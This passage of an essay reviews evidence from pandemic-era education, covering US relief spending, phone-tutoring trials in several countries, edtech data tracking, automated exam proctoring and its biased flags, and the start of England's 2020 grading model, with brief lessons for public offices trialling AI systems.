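Congress gave schools about $190 billion in three packages during 2020 and 2021. It wanted to pay quickly, so it used the existing Title I formula, which sends federal money to districts with many poor children. Hough (2026), in *U.S. Learning Rebound Underway According to Education Scorecard*, quotes Kane as explaining that schools were still closed and nobody yet knew how much learning pupils had lost. In Massachusetts, Springfield received about $10,000 per pupil and Framingham, which is not especially rich, about $2,500.

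Poverty was only a rough guide to how much help districts needed. Low-poverty districts that taught mostly in remote or hybrid form lost 27 per cent of a year's learning and received aid worth less than 15 per cent of an annual budget. High-poverty districts that stayed open lost a fifth of a year or less and received about a third of a budget. High-poverty districts that mostly closed their classrooms lost nearly 40 per cent of a year and received about the same share of a budget, so they would have had to spend almost all of it on catching up. Even intensive tutoring for every pupil, which typically gains 0.38 s.d. in maths, would not have made up the 0.44 s.d. lost in high-poverty schools that were remote for most of the year.

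The law required much less than that. Only the last and largest package, worth $120 billion, reserved any money for academic recovery. It set aside 20 per cent, which is about $24 billion, or an eighth of all the relief. Districts could decide what counted as academic recovery. According to an analysis of their plans that Goldhaber and colleagues cite, the average district intended to spend 28 per cent on it and the rest on buildings, technology, staffing and health.

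Chalkbeat's *Federal COVID relief dollars improved student test scores, two new studies find* (2024) reports that the federal government also did not require detailed reports on how districts spent the money. Researchers could estimate the overall effect only because quirks in the Title I formula gave similar districts very different sums. Kane, Reardon and their colleagues found that an extra $1,000 per pupil raised maths scores by 0.03 of a grade, or about six days of learning, and reading scores by 0.018 of a grade, according to the Center for Education Policy Research's *New Research Finds Federal Pandemic Relief Aided Academic Recovery* (2024). The poorest districts received $7,700 per pupil. If every dollar had had the same effect, that would have recovered about 0.23 of a grade in maths, a third of what their pupils had lost. An update reported by Stanford (2025) put the average gain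 in those districts at only a tenth of a grade.

A study by Dan Goldhaber and Grace Falken found a similar effect in maths. Goldhaber credited federal aid with about 35 per cent of the progress that pupils made between the end of 2022 and the end of 2023, according to Education Week (2024). The aid also had a larger effect in districts with fewer Black and Hispanic pupils, and its effect looked smaller once the researchers allowed for differences between states. They could not explain why. Kane's team knew how much aid districts were due to receive but not how much they had spent, so it may have underestimated the effect of each dollar.

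Neither team could tell whether tutoring, summer school or extra counsellors had made the difference. "We blew an opportunity to learn more," Kane said. Some districts did their own checks. Birmingham, Alabama, added four voluntary week-long sessions to its school year. Research commissioned by the district found that pupils who attended overtook classmates who had started the year ahead of them but stayed away. This is weak evidence that the sessions worked, because pupils chose whether to attend. The district could have run a randomised trial by drawing lots whenever a session had more applicants than places.

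Congress had a good reason for its loose rules. In spring 2021 nobody knew how much pupils had lost or what reopening would cost, and districts were better placed than Washington to see what they needed. But Congress could have let districts spend as they liked and still required each of them to record, in a common format, what it bought and which pupils used it. A government that gives its offices emergency money for AI systems can set the same condition when it pays, before anyone knows which systems will work.

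## Tutoring by phone: trials run during the closures

During the closures, a charity in Botswana with a few dozen callers learned which kinds of help worked because it chose at random which families received it. American districts spent billions of dollars on recovery, but researchers could not tell which kinds of help had worked there. Trials in Botswana, Sierra Leone and five other countries enrolled about 26,000 families in total. Weekly phone calls taught children some arithmetic in six of the seven countries but made no measurable difference in Sierra Leone.

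### Botswana's lottery

The charity, then called Young 1ove and now Youth Impact, already ran catch-up lessons in primary schools with the education ministry. A few days before schools closed on 20 March 2020, its staff collected 7,550 phone numbers from pupils, parents and teachers. Over the next two weeks they called the numbers, and 4,550 families agreed to take part. A lottery then split these families into three equal groups (Angrist, Bergman and Matsheng, 2020, *School's Out*). One group received a weekly text message with a few sums, another received the texts and a weekly call of up to 20 minutes, and the third received neither.

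Each of the 64 callers looked after about 24 families. In fewer than half of the calls, the caller asked the parent to put the phone on speaker, went through the week's problems with the child and set another problem. In 37 per cent the caller spoke only to the parent, and 18 per cent of attempts failed, usually because nobody was available. Callers spent more than half of their time on follow-up and logistics, such as waiting while the family found somewhere to sit. During a two-week pilot, the team had dropped a game of tossing stones into circles because it was too hard to explain by phone.

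The researchers also tested the children by phone. An assessor asked the parent to give the child some privacy, then read out two-digit problems in order of difficulty, from addition to division. Children had two minutes for each problem, and an answer counted only if they could explain how they had reached it. Almost no callers tested families they had tutored. Phone testing cost about $4.40 a child, compared with about $62.50 for an international reading test that Botswana joined in 2011, according to Angrist, Bergman and colleagues (2020) in *Practical lessons for phone-based assessments of learning*.

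After four months, children who received calls and texts scored 0.12 standard deviations higher than children who received neither, slightly more than the median education programme achieves. Texts alone had no detectable effect. The researchers lost touch with 35 per cent of families, at similar rates in each group. They released these results in November 2020, eight months after schools closed, and a follow-up trial began in Kenya the next month.

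### The same programme in five countries

Youth Impact helped partners in India, Kenya, Nepal, the Philippines and Uganda to copy the programme, and trained their trainers entirely by voice and video call. Angrist, Ainomugisha and colleagues (2026) published the results in *Nature* as *Mobile education builds resilience during shocks in five countries*. The five trials ran between December 2020 and July 2022 and enrolled 16,936 households, each with one child in the early years of primary school.

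The basic design was the same as in Botswana, except that India had no texts-only group. Calls lasted 20 minutes and came once a week, for eight weeks in most countries. Each call ended with one problem at the level the child had just practised. A child who got an addition problem wrong did more addition the following week instead of moving on to subtraction. This matching mattered because pupils were far behind the curriculum. *Building Resilient Education Systems* (Angrist, Ainomugisha and colleagues, 2023), the working paper that preceded the Nature article, reports that 36 per cent of pupils in the four countries with comparable starting tests could not do any of the four operations.

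Across the five countries, calls and texts together raised scores by 0.32 s.d., enough to move a child from the middle of the class to ahead of about 63 per cent of it. Texts alone raised them by 0.08 s.d. Results varied widely by country, as the table shows. The table's figures come from a Youth Impact summary that used a slightly earlier analysis. The details of callers and closures for the five later trials come from *Phone-Based Tutoring to Support Learning during School Closures*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials.

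| Country, in order of trial | Who made the calls | Schools during the trial | Texts alone (s.d.) | Texts and calls (s.d.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botswana | Charity staff | Closed, then partly reopened | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Kenya | Pupils' own teachers, at private schools | Reopened partway through | −0.02 | 0.09 |
| Nepal | Government teachers or charity tutors | Reopened partway, with more closures | 0.05 | 0.14 |
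| India (Telangana) | Teachers from the pupils' schools | Partly closed | Not tested | 0.21 |
| Philippines | Government teachers or charity tutors | Closed throughout | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| Uganda | Community volunteers | Closed throughout | 0.21 | 0.89 |

Uganda's results raise the average effect considerably. The simple average for the other four countries in the Nature study is 0.22 s.d., and the effects in Kenya and Nepal are about what an ordinary successful programme achieves. In Uganda, the share of fourth-year pupils in the comparison group who could divide fell from about 17 per cent before the trial to 10 per cent at the end. Among pupils who received calls, 48 per cent could divide at the end.

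### Government teachers and the cost per child

Because many programmes work when a charity runs them and fail when a government takes over, the researchers in Nepal and the Philippines also randomly assigned each family to calls from either government teachers or charity tutors. On a scale from 0 (no operations) to 4 (division), children gained 0.40 of a level when government teachers called and 0.30 when charity tutors did. The difference could easily be due to chance, but there was no sign that government teachers did worse.

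The two groups of callers were fairly similar, at least in the Philippines, where the research charity hired its tutors from among applicants for government teaching jobs, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Building Resilient Education Systems* (2023). The government teachers also had training and weekly monitoring that an ordinary ministry programme might lack. In Nepal, 81 per cent of the eligible maths teachers the researchers contacted wanted to take part, so the results apply to willing teachers, though they were a large majority.

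The programme cost about $11 a child. Angrist and colleagues calculate that $100 buys the equivalent of 3.6 extra years of good schooling, which puts the programme among the ten most cost-effective of 150 that researchers have compared. Since $100 pays for about nine children, that is roughly 0.4 of a year each. This figure needs care because it converts a gain on a few sums into years of schooling in every subject. J-PAL notes that the comparison does not cover everything pupils would learn at school.

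### Calls that followed a radio script

A trial in Sierra Leone began when the school operator Rising Academies collected pupils' phone numbers in the two days before schools closed. *Live tutoring calls did not improve learning during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Crawfurd, Evans and colleagues, 2023) reports on the trial, which covered 4,399 pupils from 25 government schools. All the families were due to receive text reminders about the government's radio lessons. A lottery assigned half of them to also receive two calls a week, one in maths and one in reading, from either government teachers or the operator's own teachers. The calls followed a script that reviewed the latest radio episode.

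Sixteen weeks of calls had no effect on test scores in maths or language. The estimates rule out gains of more than 0.08 s.d. in maths and 0.05 s.d. in language, or 0.12 and 0.15 s.d. under more cautious assumptions about the pupils the researchers could not trace. The calls cost $40 a child, nearly four times as much as in the five-country trials, although that sum includes teachers' salaries and the two studies may not have counted costs in the same way.

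Pupils described some practical problems. Parents who worked all day took the phone with them, so some children had their lesson in a noisy market or late in the evening. One child admitted pretending to understand because they were tired. Some teachers spoke Krio and English but not the local language, Mende. More than a third of the children who received calls had never listened to the radio lessons, so the script reviewed material they had not heard.

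Crawfurd and colleagues describe a separate trial in Kenya in which neither five-minute check-ins nor 15-minute tutoring calls improved maths scores, because the pupils studied less at other times. They also describe a trial in Bangladesh in which university students gave 30-minute calls and maths scores rose by 0.56 standard deviations.

Text messages have a mixed record too. *Nudging parents and teachers to improve learning and reduce child labor* (Wolf and Lichand, 2023) reports a trial of twice-weekly text or audio messages, sent for a year in 100 schools in Côte d'Ivoire. Messages to parents produced no statistically significant gain in learning, and there were weak signs that they increased child labour.

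Lichand, Christen and Van Egeraat (2024) had better results in the Brazilian state of Goiás with messages that contained no lessons (*Neglecting students’ socio-emotional skills magnified learning losses during the pandemic*). For nearly a year, texts to pupils or their parents in some of 87 high schools encouraged pupils to stay motivated and manage their emotions. Portuguese scores rose by 0.21 s.d. and maths scores by 0.10 s.d., though the maths estimate is uncertain. The trial covered 18,256 pupils, but these figures come from about 1,340 who sat an additional test. On the statewide exam, the difference in average scores between schools with and without messages was too small to distinguish from chance.

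### Why some calls worked

Angrist and colleagues think their trials differed from Sierra Leone's mainly in that their callers matched lessons to each child. They also point out that callers correctly judged the level of 51 per cent of pupils in Nepal and 82 per cent in Uganda, where the effect was much larger. This explanation is plausible, but a pattern across a few countries can't establish it, because closures, callers and pupils also differed.

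The Botswana trial directly tested matching problems to the child's level. From the fifth week, the team randomized families again and gave some of them matched problems. On the basic operations, matched calls raised scores by only 0.07 s.d., while unmatched calls raised them by 0.17 s.d. Matched calls did better on fractions, with gains of 0.11 s.d. compared with 0.05 s.d. for unmatched calls. Angrist and colleagues suggest that callers may have been adjusting to the child anyway, without formal instructions. If so, a script that left little room to adjust may have held back the Sierra Leone callers.

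Crawfurd and colleagues also suggested that charity staff and university students might have been better tutors than ordinary teachers. Later results from Nepal and the Philippines count against this, as does the large gain in Uganda, where the callers were volunteers. Crawfurd and colleagues suggested too that only keen families might have signed up for the successful trials. But in Botswana 71 per cent of the families staff reached agreed to take part, and in Sierra Leone the calls had no larger effect on pupils with better-educated parents or higher starting scores.

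The number of calls mattered less than one might expect. In Sierra Leone, the operator's own teachers made 59 per cent of their planned calls and government teachers only 41 per cent, yet the two groups' pupils scored the same. In the five-country trials, 70 to 80 per cent of families took part each week, but better attendance would probably have helped in Sierra Leone only if the calls had taught something. The evidence best fits the view that a call works when the tutor can find out what the child does not know and teach that, but no trial has compared a free conversation with a radio script in the same country.

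### How large the gains really were

Parents may help children during a phone test. The time limit and the requirement that children explain their answers reduce this risk, and when the researchers in Kenya tested the same children by phone and in person, they found no detectable difference in the results. But Kenya had the smallest effect of the five countries, so this check doesn't show whether the much larger gains in Uganda and the Philippines would also have appeared in in-person tests. Crawfurd and colleagues cite two other studies, in Kenya and Côte d'Ivoire, in which children's phone scores matched their in-person scores only loosely.

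Children who received calls had spent weeks answering sums by phone, so they may have found the test format easier than other children did. The researchers included a riddle in Botswana, and similar tasks later, to check whether these children simply tried harder, and found no evidence that they did. These children also did better on fractions, which the calls had not covered, and this is good evidence of real learning. In the five-country trials, the share who could solve a fraction problem rose by 6.4 percentage points, much less than the 13.5-point rise for division.

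The trials also measured a narrow outcome. A programme that teaches four arithmetic operations for eight weeks and then tests them should produce a bigger effect than one judged on a year's curriculum, so it is misleading to say that the calls were three times as effective as a typical education programme. They taught basic arithmetic very well for the price, but the five-country trials provide no evidence about reading, science or writing. The final surveys took place a few months after the calls ended, so nobody yet knows how long the gains lasted.

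The results also leave out some children. About a quarter of the families chosen for the final survey in the five countries did not respond. In Sierra Leone, researchers visited the pupils they could not reach by phone and eventually traced 90 per cent. The pupils who were hardest to reach lived outside the capital or had parents with no schooling. A trial run mostly by phone provides little evidence about families like these, and none about families without a phone.

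Several of the researchers worked for the organisations that ran the programme. The team did not register a new analysis plan for the five trials, so it had some freedom to choose its main measure after seeing the data. The working paper gave most weight to a pooled score, but the Nature article emphasises each country's gain in operations. Both versions show clear gains and the researchers have published their data, so this freedom could have affected the size of the effect but is unlikely to have created it.

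The effects grew with each trial. Angrist and colleagues credit this partly to experience, as callers got better at judging a child's level, and partly to greater need, because the last two trials took place in countries where schools stayed shut for nearly two years. Because the later trials also took place during longer closures, the five results can't separate the two causes. The Botswana trial gives some evidence that need mattered. Calls and texts there reduced the number of children who could do no operations by 52 per cent while schools were shut, but by only 31 per cent after they partly reopened, though families may also have grown tired of the calls by then. If need was the main cause, the same programme will achieve less in countries whose schools are open. This matters for the Indian state of Karnataka, where the government has committed to reaching more than a million pupils.

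### Why a phone call could beat an online lesson

A programme's benefit to a whole population depends on how many children use it and how much each user learns. If an online course raised its users' scores by 0.40 s.d. but only 5 per cent of children used it, the average gain across all children would be 0.02 s.d. A weekly call that raised scores by 0.20 s.d. and reached 75 per cent of children would produce an average gain of 0.15 s.d.

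These invented figures are close to what happened. In low-income countries more than 70 per cent of households have access to a mobile phone, far more than have internet access. Fewer than 5 per cent of the families in the Philippine trial used radio or television lessons. In Uganda, 29 per cent of households used radio lessons and under 12 per cent used television or online ones. Callers could also agree a time with the family, whereas a broadcast went out once, at a set time.

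The text messages reached the same phones as the calls but taught children little or nothing in most countries, so the live tutor was probably the most valuable part of the programme. None of these trials compared calls with online lessons directly, so the case against online lessons rests on how few children used them. The results also don't show that an automated tutor, such as a chatbot that messages a parent's phone, would do as well as a person, because the text messages were the automated part of the programme and they mostly failed.

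### Testing while the service runs

Botswana's trial did not delay help to families. The charity's 64 callers could serve about 1,500 families, a third of those who had agreed to take part, so the other two thirds would have gone without calls even without a trial. Drawing lots was a fair way to share out the calls and cost almost nothing extra. In the five-country trials, families in the comparison groups could join the programme later.

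A comparison group was most useful where the programme failed. In Sierra Leone, parents who received calls talked to their children about school more often, and 99.7 per cent of pupils went back when schools reopened. But the pupils who received no calls went back at the same rate and learned just as much. Without that comparison, an official could have declared the calls a success.

Youth Impact could move quickly because it already had staff in schools, a tested way of teaching and experience of running quick trials, and it had the phone numbers before schools closed. It also needed only a short test that it could give by phone. Even so, a trial can finish too late to help in the emergency it was designed for. The Sierra Leone researchers finished testing pupils in January 2021, three months after schools had reopened, so their result could only help with the next closure. The Botswana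 team avoided this delay by testing some children partway through. They found that parents often misjudged what their child could do, and used the test results to match the problems to each child.

Hospitals ran fast trials of COVID-19 drugs in the same period, and a public office could do something similar with an AI system. If it can install the system in only ten of its thirty branches this month, it can choose the ten by lottery. Staff who do not run the system can then check a sample of decisions from all thirty branches, using the same method for each.

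However, a useless call in the phone trials could at worst waste an hour or two of a family's time, whereas a faulty benefits system can stop somebody's income. In a trial of such a system, a member of staff with the power to overrule it should check every decision to refuse or stop a payment before it takes effect. These checks would make the trial slower and more expensive, but the office would still learn whether the system was faster and more accurate than its existing process before extending it to the other twenty branches.

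## Software that tracked pupils and watched their exams

Families in the phone trials could turn down the calls and lose only the tutoring. Families had much less choice about the software that schools and universities adopted in 2020. In Istanbul, a teacher told a nine-year-old that he had to use several online platforms every day to be marked present. University students who objected to taking an exam on camera could lose the credit. Many of the learning apps passed children's data to advertising companies, and some of the exam software flagged honest students as suspects.

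### An audit of 163 learning products

Human Rights Watch's *How Dare They Peep into My Private Life?* (2022) audited 163 edtech products that authorities in 49 countries, including São Paulo's, recommended or bought for online lessons. The campaign group concluded that 145 of them (89 per cent) handled children's data in ways that endangered or violated their rights. These products gave 196 other companies, most of them in advertising, personal data or access to it. The data could include a child's location, contacts, classroom activity and type of phone. Human Rights Watch's earlier *Governments Harm Children's Rights in Online Learning* (2022) counted 146 such products out of 164.

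The auditors turned 73 Android apps back into readable code and looked for functions that could collect or send data. A specialist then ran eight of the apps to see what data they sent and where. Four children, in India, Indonesia, South Africa and Turkey, also used an app on their own phones for a day so the specialist could check the results against real use. For websites, the auditors used Blacklight, a free tool that loads a page as a visitor would and records any trackers. They ran it through connections in each product's own country, because some sites tracked visitors less in countries with stricter privacy laws.

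The 89 per cent figure combines products that sent data during the tests with products that only contained code capable of sending it. An app may contain code that can switch on a microphone and never use it. The auditors also couldn't see what the receiving companies did with the data, and the same tracker can be used to find faults or target advertising. They tested only the pages before the login on websites that admitted only verified pupils. The audit is therefore strong evidence that tracking code was widespread in 2021, but weaker evidence of how much harm it did.

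There is also strong evidence that ministries did not check whether the products they recommended protected privacy. Human Rights Watch found no government that had run a technical privacy test on them, although the tests were free. Most of the products cost governments nothing directly, which may have made checking seem less necessary. Paying for software did not guarantee privacy. Of the 42 governments that built their own products, 39 built at least one that put children's data at risk.

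In March 2020, ministries could not have known whether an app taught children anything, because that takes months to find out, but they could have checked much sooner whether a website contained advertising trackers. Similarly, an office that installs an AI system in a hurry may have to wait for good evidence of its accuracy, but it can ask where people's data will go, and test the answer, before anyone uses the system.

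### Who was responsible for the data

Human Rights Watch sent its findings to 95 edtech companies, 199 advertising-technology companies and the 49 governments. By the day before publication, 48 edtech companies, 78 advertising companies and 10 governments had replied. Several edtech companies denied collecting children's data. Others said that the pages in question were for parents and teachers, or that the virtual classrooms behind the login were properly protected. Advertising companies said they had not known they were receiving children's data and that their clients were responsible for not sending it.

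The companies have a fair point about pages for adults, but governments had recommended those pages to children. Two months later, Human Rights Watch (2022) published its technical evidence and a privacy profile of each product so parents and companies could check the findings. It noted that most children could avoid the tracking only by giving up formal lessons.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, brought a case against Edmodo, a company that offered virtual classrooms to schools. According to the law firm Hunton, the FTC alleged that Edmodo collected pupils' names, email addresses, birth dates, phone numbers and device identifiers, and used the data for advertising without properly notifying parents or getting their consent. Edmodo had left schools and teachers to get that consent, which FTC (2023) treated as unlawfully outsourcing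 its own duty. The FTC's order also barred Edmodo from requiring pupils to give more personal data than they need to take part in an online activity, which no FTC order had done before.

The order came too late to help the pupils of 2020. THE Journal's *FTC Suit Against Edmodo is a Warning Shot for Ed Tech* (2023) reports that the company had collected data on at least 36 million American children and closed its American service in September 2022, after the investigation began. The case is more useful as a warning to other companies. It also shows why a school should ask how a free product makes its money, as one of the lawyers in the article advises.

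### Why universities watched exams, and how

Universities supervised exams remotely because they had to keep awarding degrees that employers would trust, and students sitting an exam alone at home can easily look things up. Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues review earlier studies of the problem in *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio*. In one, unsupervised students scored 14 per cent higher than supervised students and took twice as long. In another, scores fell by 10 to 20 per cent after a university introduced monitoring software. A third study found a gap of only 3 per cent and suggested that anxiety about the camera, rather than less cheating, explained the lower scores. Dropping exams also carried risks, as England found in 2020 when it used an algorithm to award school grades.

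Proctoring, the American term for invigilating an exam, spread quickly. An April 2020 poll by the non-profit EDUCAUSE found that 54 per cent of higher-education institutions were using remote proctoring, according to Insight Into Diversity's *Students Raise Concerns About Equity and Privacy of Online Exam Technology*. Products differ, but a typical automated exam goes like this:

1. The student installs a browser or browser extension that can block other programs, then holds an identity card up to the webcam.
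2. The student turns the camera around the room to show that there are no notes or helpers. This is the room scan.
3. During the exam, the software records video and sound, and sometimes keystrokes. Face detection checks that there is a face in view, and only one. Other functions register head and eye movements, noise and attempts to open another window.
4. The software combines these signals into a score. Proctorio, a widely used product, gives each student a suspicion score from 0 to 100, based partly on how far their behaviour differs from the group's average. Teachers can change how much each signal counts. By default, a score of 60 or more is high.
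5. Staff check the recordings, usually concentrating on the moments or students that the software has flagged. At Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences' *Online Proctoring* page, the rule is that reviewers only report possible fraud, and the examination board investigates and decides.

Scores based on unusual behaviour are bound to flag some students who behave unusually for innocent reasons. Hybrid Pedagogy points out that eye tracking may flag blind or autistic students, and that software may flag students who read questions aloud or who fidget because of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

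### Six planted cheaters

Bergmans and colleagues tested Proctorio at the University of Twente in the Netherlands with 30 paid volunteers from its computer science degree. They asked six volunteers to cheat in ways they devised themselves, and five to act nervously but honestly. The other 19 took the test normally. Six staff members then reviewed the recordings without knowing which students had which role.

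The software flagged none of the six cheaters. Staff caught one of them and wrongly suspected one of the 24 honest students. Another Dutch university recommended that staff always review the fifth of students with the highest suspicion scores, but only one of the cheaters ranked that high under the default settings. Even when the researchers adjusted the settings for each cheater, knowing exactly what that student had done, three of the six stayed outside the top fifth.

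Human review did little better because it depended heavily on the software. Staff watched a whole recording only if its score was above 30, looked at the highlighted moments for scores from 21 to 30, and made only a spot check for lower scores. All of them found full recordings so boring that they switched to clicking on the highlights. The cameras showed nothing below the student's chest, and many room scans were too fast and blurred to be useful. A public office that relies on staff to catch an AI system's mistakes could have the same problem if staff look only at the cases the system flags.

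Six cheaters are too few to give a precise detection rate. A system that caught one cheater in three would still miss all six about one time in eleven. The volunteers were also unusually skilled with computers, shared ideas with each other and had nothing at stake. But the researchers asked them to use technical methods only because an earlier, informal test had suggested that Proctorio could hardly detect simple ones such as paper notes. A Proctorio spokesperson responded by citing three other studies with larger samples from several disciplines, according to a news report reposted on downes.ca.

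Proctoring may still discourage cheating. Most of the Twente volunteers thought it would, and Bergmans and colleagues compare it to a placebo, which works because people believe in it. The fall in scores after other universities introduced monitoring fits this view. *Online proctored assessment during COVID-19*, a study of a Dutch economics programme, also found no convincing evidence that students cheated more in proctored online exams than in supervised exams on campus. But if the effect depends on belief, it may weaken as students learn how little the software detects.

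### Flags by skin tone

If face detection fails more often on darker skin, the software will treat some students as absent while they sit in front of the camera. In New York in 2020, the exam software Examplify told Areeb Khan, a law student taking a practice bar exam, that the lighting was too poor to identify a face. Khan tried the bathroom, the brightest room in the apartment, but that didn't help, and Khan began to suspect that the software was failing because of Khan's dark skin, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Online exams raise concerns of racial bias in facial recognition*.

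Yoder-Himes and colleagues (2022), in *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software*, looked for this pattern at the University of Louisville. They studied 357 students in four large science courses in autumn 2020, using one exam from each course. The software was Respondus Monitor, which flags incidents and then gives each recording a low, medium or high priority for review. The researchers sorted students into three groups by skin tone, using photographs taken at the start of the exam.

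| Skin tone | Students | Average flags per exam | Share of exam with face detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker | 41 | 6.07 | 78 per cent |
| Medium | 187 | 1.91 | 87 per cent |
| Lighter | 129 | 1.19 | 92 per cent |

Most of the extra flags were for being "missing from frame". Women with darker skin generally received the most flags, although the sample included only 24 such women. To check whether behaviour could explain the gap, the researchers watched the 298 recordings still available. They saw no significant differences between the groups in cheating, noise or how often students moved out of view. Students with darker or medium skin were slightly more likely to have a light behind or beside them, which makes a face harder to detect. Better lighting might have prevented some flags, but the researchers thought the difference in lighting was too small to explain the whole gap.

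The study covers one version of one product at one university, and the darker-skinned group was small. A few students with very many flags could also have raised the average to 6.07, though the gap in face detection supports the finding. The study does not show how many students were accused. Louisville's records listed no reported case in which the software was the main reason for suspicion and only three in which it supplied supporting evidence. Instructors told the researchers that many colleagues relied on the software but seldom reported cases formally. Even without an accusation, repeated alerts about a missing face can disrupt an exam.

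### Why most flagged students may be honest

Even software that rarely flags honest students can flag more honest students than cheaters, because honest students usually far outnumber cheaters. Suppose 1,000 students take an exam and 20 cheat. If the software flags half of the cheaters (10) and 5 per cent of the honest students (49), 83 per cent of the 59 flagged students are innocent.

The table shows how this changes with the amount of cheating and the false-flag rate, which is the share of honest students the software flags. The software catches half of the cheaters in every row.

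| Invented exam with 1,000 students | Cheaters flagged | Honest students flagged | Honest share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent cheat, 5 per cent false-flag rate | 10 | 49 | 83 per cent |
| 2 per cent cheat, 1 per cent false-flag rate | 10 | 10 | 50 per cent |
| 20 per cent cheat, 5 per cent false-flag rate | 100 | 40 | 29 per cent |

If *p* is the share of students who cheat, *s* the share of cheaters the software flags and *f* the share of honest students it flags, then the share of flagged students who are honest is *f*(1 − *p*) ÷ [*f*(1 − *p*) + *sp*]. A vendor can measure *s* and *f* in a trial, but *p* depends on the exam, so nobody can tell from the product's accuracy alone how likely it is that a flagged student cheated.

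A flag in the first row raises the chance that a student cheated from 2 per cent to 17 per cent, which is a reasonable basis for watching a recording but a very poor one for an accusation. The same arithmetic applies to fraud flags on benefit claims.

An average false-flag rate can also hide unfair differences between groups of students. If the software has trouble detecting the faces of 100 of the 980 honest students, it might flag 20 of them and 29 of the other 880. The overall rate would still be 5 per cent, but those 100 students would be about six times as likely as the others to be wrongly flagged.

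In the Louisville data, the software rated 65 students, 18 per cent of the total, as medium or high priority. Of the 12 students whose recordings showed possible cheating, it rated 8 as low priority and 4 as medium or high. If it also rated 18 per cent of the 298 students with surviving recordings as medium or high priority, it flagged about 54 of them, and only 4 of those showed any sign of cheating. The true number of cheaters is unknown, because the researchers could see only what the camera recorded and counted uncertain cases as honest.

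### A bedroom scan in court

Cleveland State University, a public university in Ohio, had no written policy requiring room scans, but the instructions in both of its proctoring products included them. In January 2021 a chemistry student named Ogletree objected to a line in a course syllabus that let proctors ask to see students' surroundings, and the professor removed it. On 17 February, about two hours before a test, the university's testing office emailed Ogletree that a proctor would check the room after all. Ogletree replied that confidential tax papers were lying around with no time to put them away, but did the scan when the proctor asked. It lasted less than a minute. Other students could see such scans, and an outside company kept the recording.

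Ogletree sued under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches by the government, and won in August 2022. In its amended opinion that December, *Ogletree v. Cleveland State University* (2022), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio weighed the student's privacy, the nature of the intrusion, the university's reason for it and the evidence that scans worked. It accepted that protecting exams was a legitimate aim and that the scan was minimally intrusive. But the room was in a private home, the pandemic had left the student few alternatives, and the university had used scans unevenly and at short notice. When the university argued that scans were routine and that no other student had ever objected, the judge answered that a common practice can still violate privacy.

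The university also offered little evidence that scans prevented cheating, beyond suggesting they might deter it. The judge noted that the university could have used other safeguards, or set a paper or project instead of a test. The reviewers at Twente had already found blurred room scans of little use.

The court protected only Ogletree, barring the university from scanning his room without either express consent or a reasonable alternative, according to the case note *Ogletree v. Cleveland State Univ* (2023). Above the Law (2022) noted that the Fourth Amendment binds public bodies but not private universities or testing companies. While it appealed, Cleveland State told students that they could not take remotely proctored exams without a room scan, and that anyone unwilling to show their home should find somewhere else to sit the exam, according to Privacy International's *Ohio teen wins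 lawsuit over bedroom surveillance in remote exams*.

PacerMonitor (2022) lists the appeal as filed on 21 September 2022, and it ended on 4 December 2023. Benne writes in *The Constitution and Online Exams* that the ruling was "later vacated for procedural reasons", which leaves the constitutional question open. He thinks a future court might find that a student who complies with a scan has consented to it. He argues that courts should then consider how much power a university has over its students and whether they knew they could refuse.

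In June 2021, a Dutch appeal court let the University of Amsterdam use proctoring software over its student council's objections because large numbers of students could not enter university buildings. Cursor's *Anti-cheating software was not secure* reports that the court might have decided differently once the crisis was over. The ruling therefore depended on the emergency, but the court set no end date for the software's use. That month, the security company Computest told Proctorio of a flaw that could have let criminals record through students' webcams and get into their email and payment accounts. Proctorio fixed it within a week.

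### Online exams without supervision

Many British universities kept online exams after the emergency and did not supervise them. Times Higher Education's *Most universities still use online exams despite cheating fears* reports on a study by Philip Newton and Michael Draper of Swansea University, who sent freedom-of-information requests to British universities. Of the 119 that answered, 93 were still running remote online exams almost four years after the last lockdown, and 60 of those said they used no proctoring service. Nine proctored all of their online exams and 23 proctored some, according to *Actively Unethical*, a blog post by the education-technology vendor Constructor.

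Pressure to supervise exams is growing again. Times Higher Education's *Ban all remote unsupervised tests ‘immediately’, urges report* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the think tank Policy Exchange urged universities to end unsupervised remote exams immediately. The think tank found that four fifths of institutions relied on assessments that could be highly vulnerable to cheating. Given the evidence on automated proctoring, universities have little reason to return to it as their main safeguard. Bergmans and colleagues suggested having a person watch a small group live, without recording, and expected this to deter casual cheating as well as automated proctoring does. Their student volunteers preferred exams on campus, with proctoring only for people who cannot get there.

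## England's exam grades of 2020

On 18 March 2020, two days before schools in England closed, the education secretary told Parliament that the summer's exams would not take place, to help slow the spread of the virus. Pupils still needed grades for GCSEs, which most take at about 16, and for A-levels, because universities usually make offers to 18-year-olds conditional on their A-level grades. Ofqual, England's exam regulator, had less than five months to produce about 718,000 A-level grades and 4.8 million GCSE grades without any exam papers to mark.

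On 31 March the education secretary directed Ofqual to apply a common standard across schools and, as far as possible, to keep the spread of grades similar to that of earlier years. Ofqual's technical report, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), sets out how the regulator tried to do both.

### Why teachers' grades looked too generous

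In early June, schools sent in the grade each pupil would most likely have achieved in each subject, along with a ranking of the pupils within each grade. Ofqual wanted the ranking because research suggests teachers are better at judging which pupils are stronger than at predicting exact grades. In earlier studies, about half of predicted grades were right, a third were too high and a sixth were too low.

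The teachers' grades for 2020 were far higher than any earlier year's results. They would have given an A or A* (the top grade) to 37.7 per cent of A-level entries, compared with 25.2 per cent in 2019. That share had changed by only about one percentage point the year before. Only 0.3 per cent of entries would have failed, down from 2.5 per cent in 2019. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had predicted how pupils would perform on a good day. Some pupils have a bad day every year and nobody knows in advance which ones, so predictions that are reasonable for each pupil add up to results that no real year group would achieve.

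Some schools also graded more generously than others. If Ofqual had accepted every teacher's grade, pupils from strict schools would have competed for university places against pupils from lenient ones. In normal years exam boards train teachers who mark coursework and then check their marking. During lockdown Ofqual could not bring teachers to a common standard beforehand, so it decided to adjust their grades afterwards.

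### How the model turned past results into grades

Ofqual compared 11 versions of a statistical model and chose the one it called direct centre-level performance, a "centre" being a school or college. For each A-level subject at each school, the exam boards did the following:

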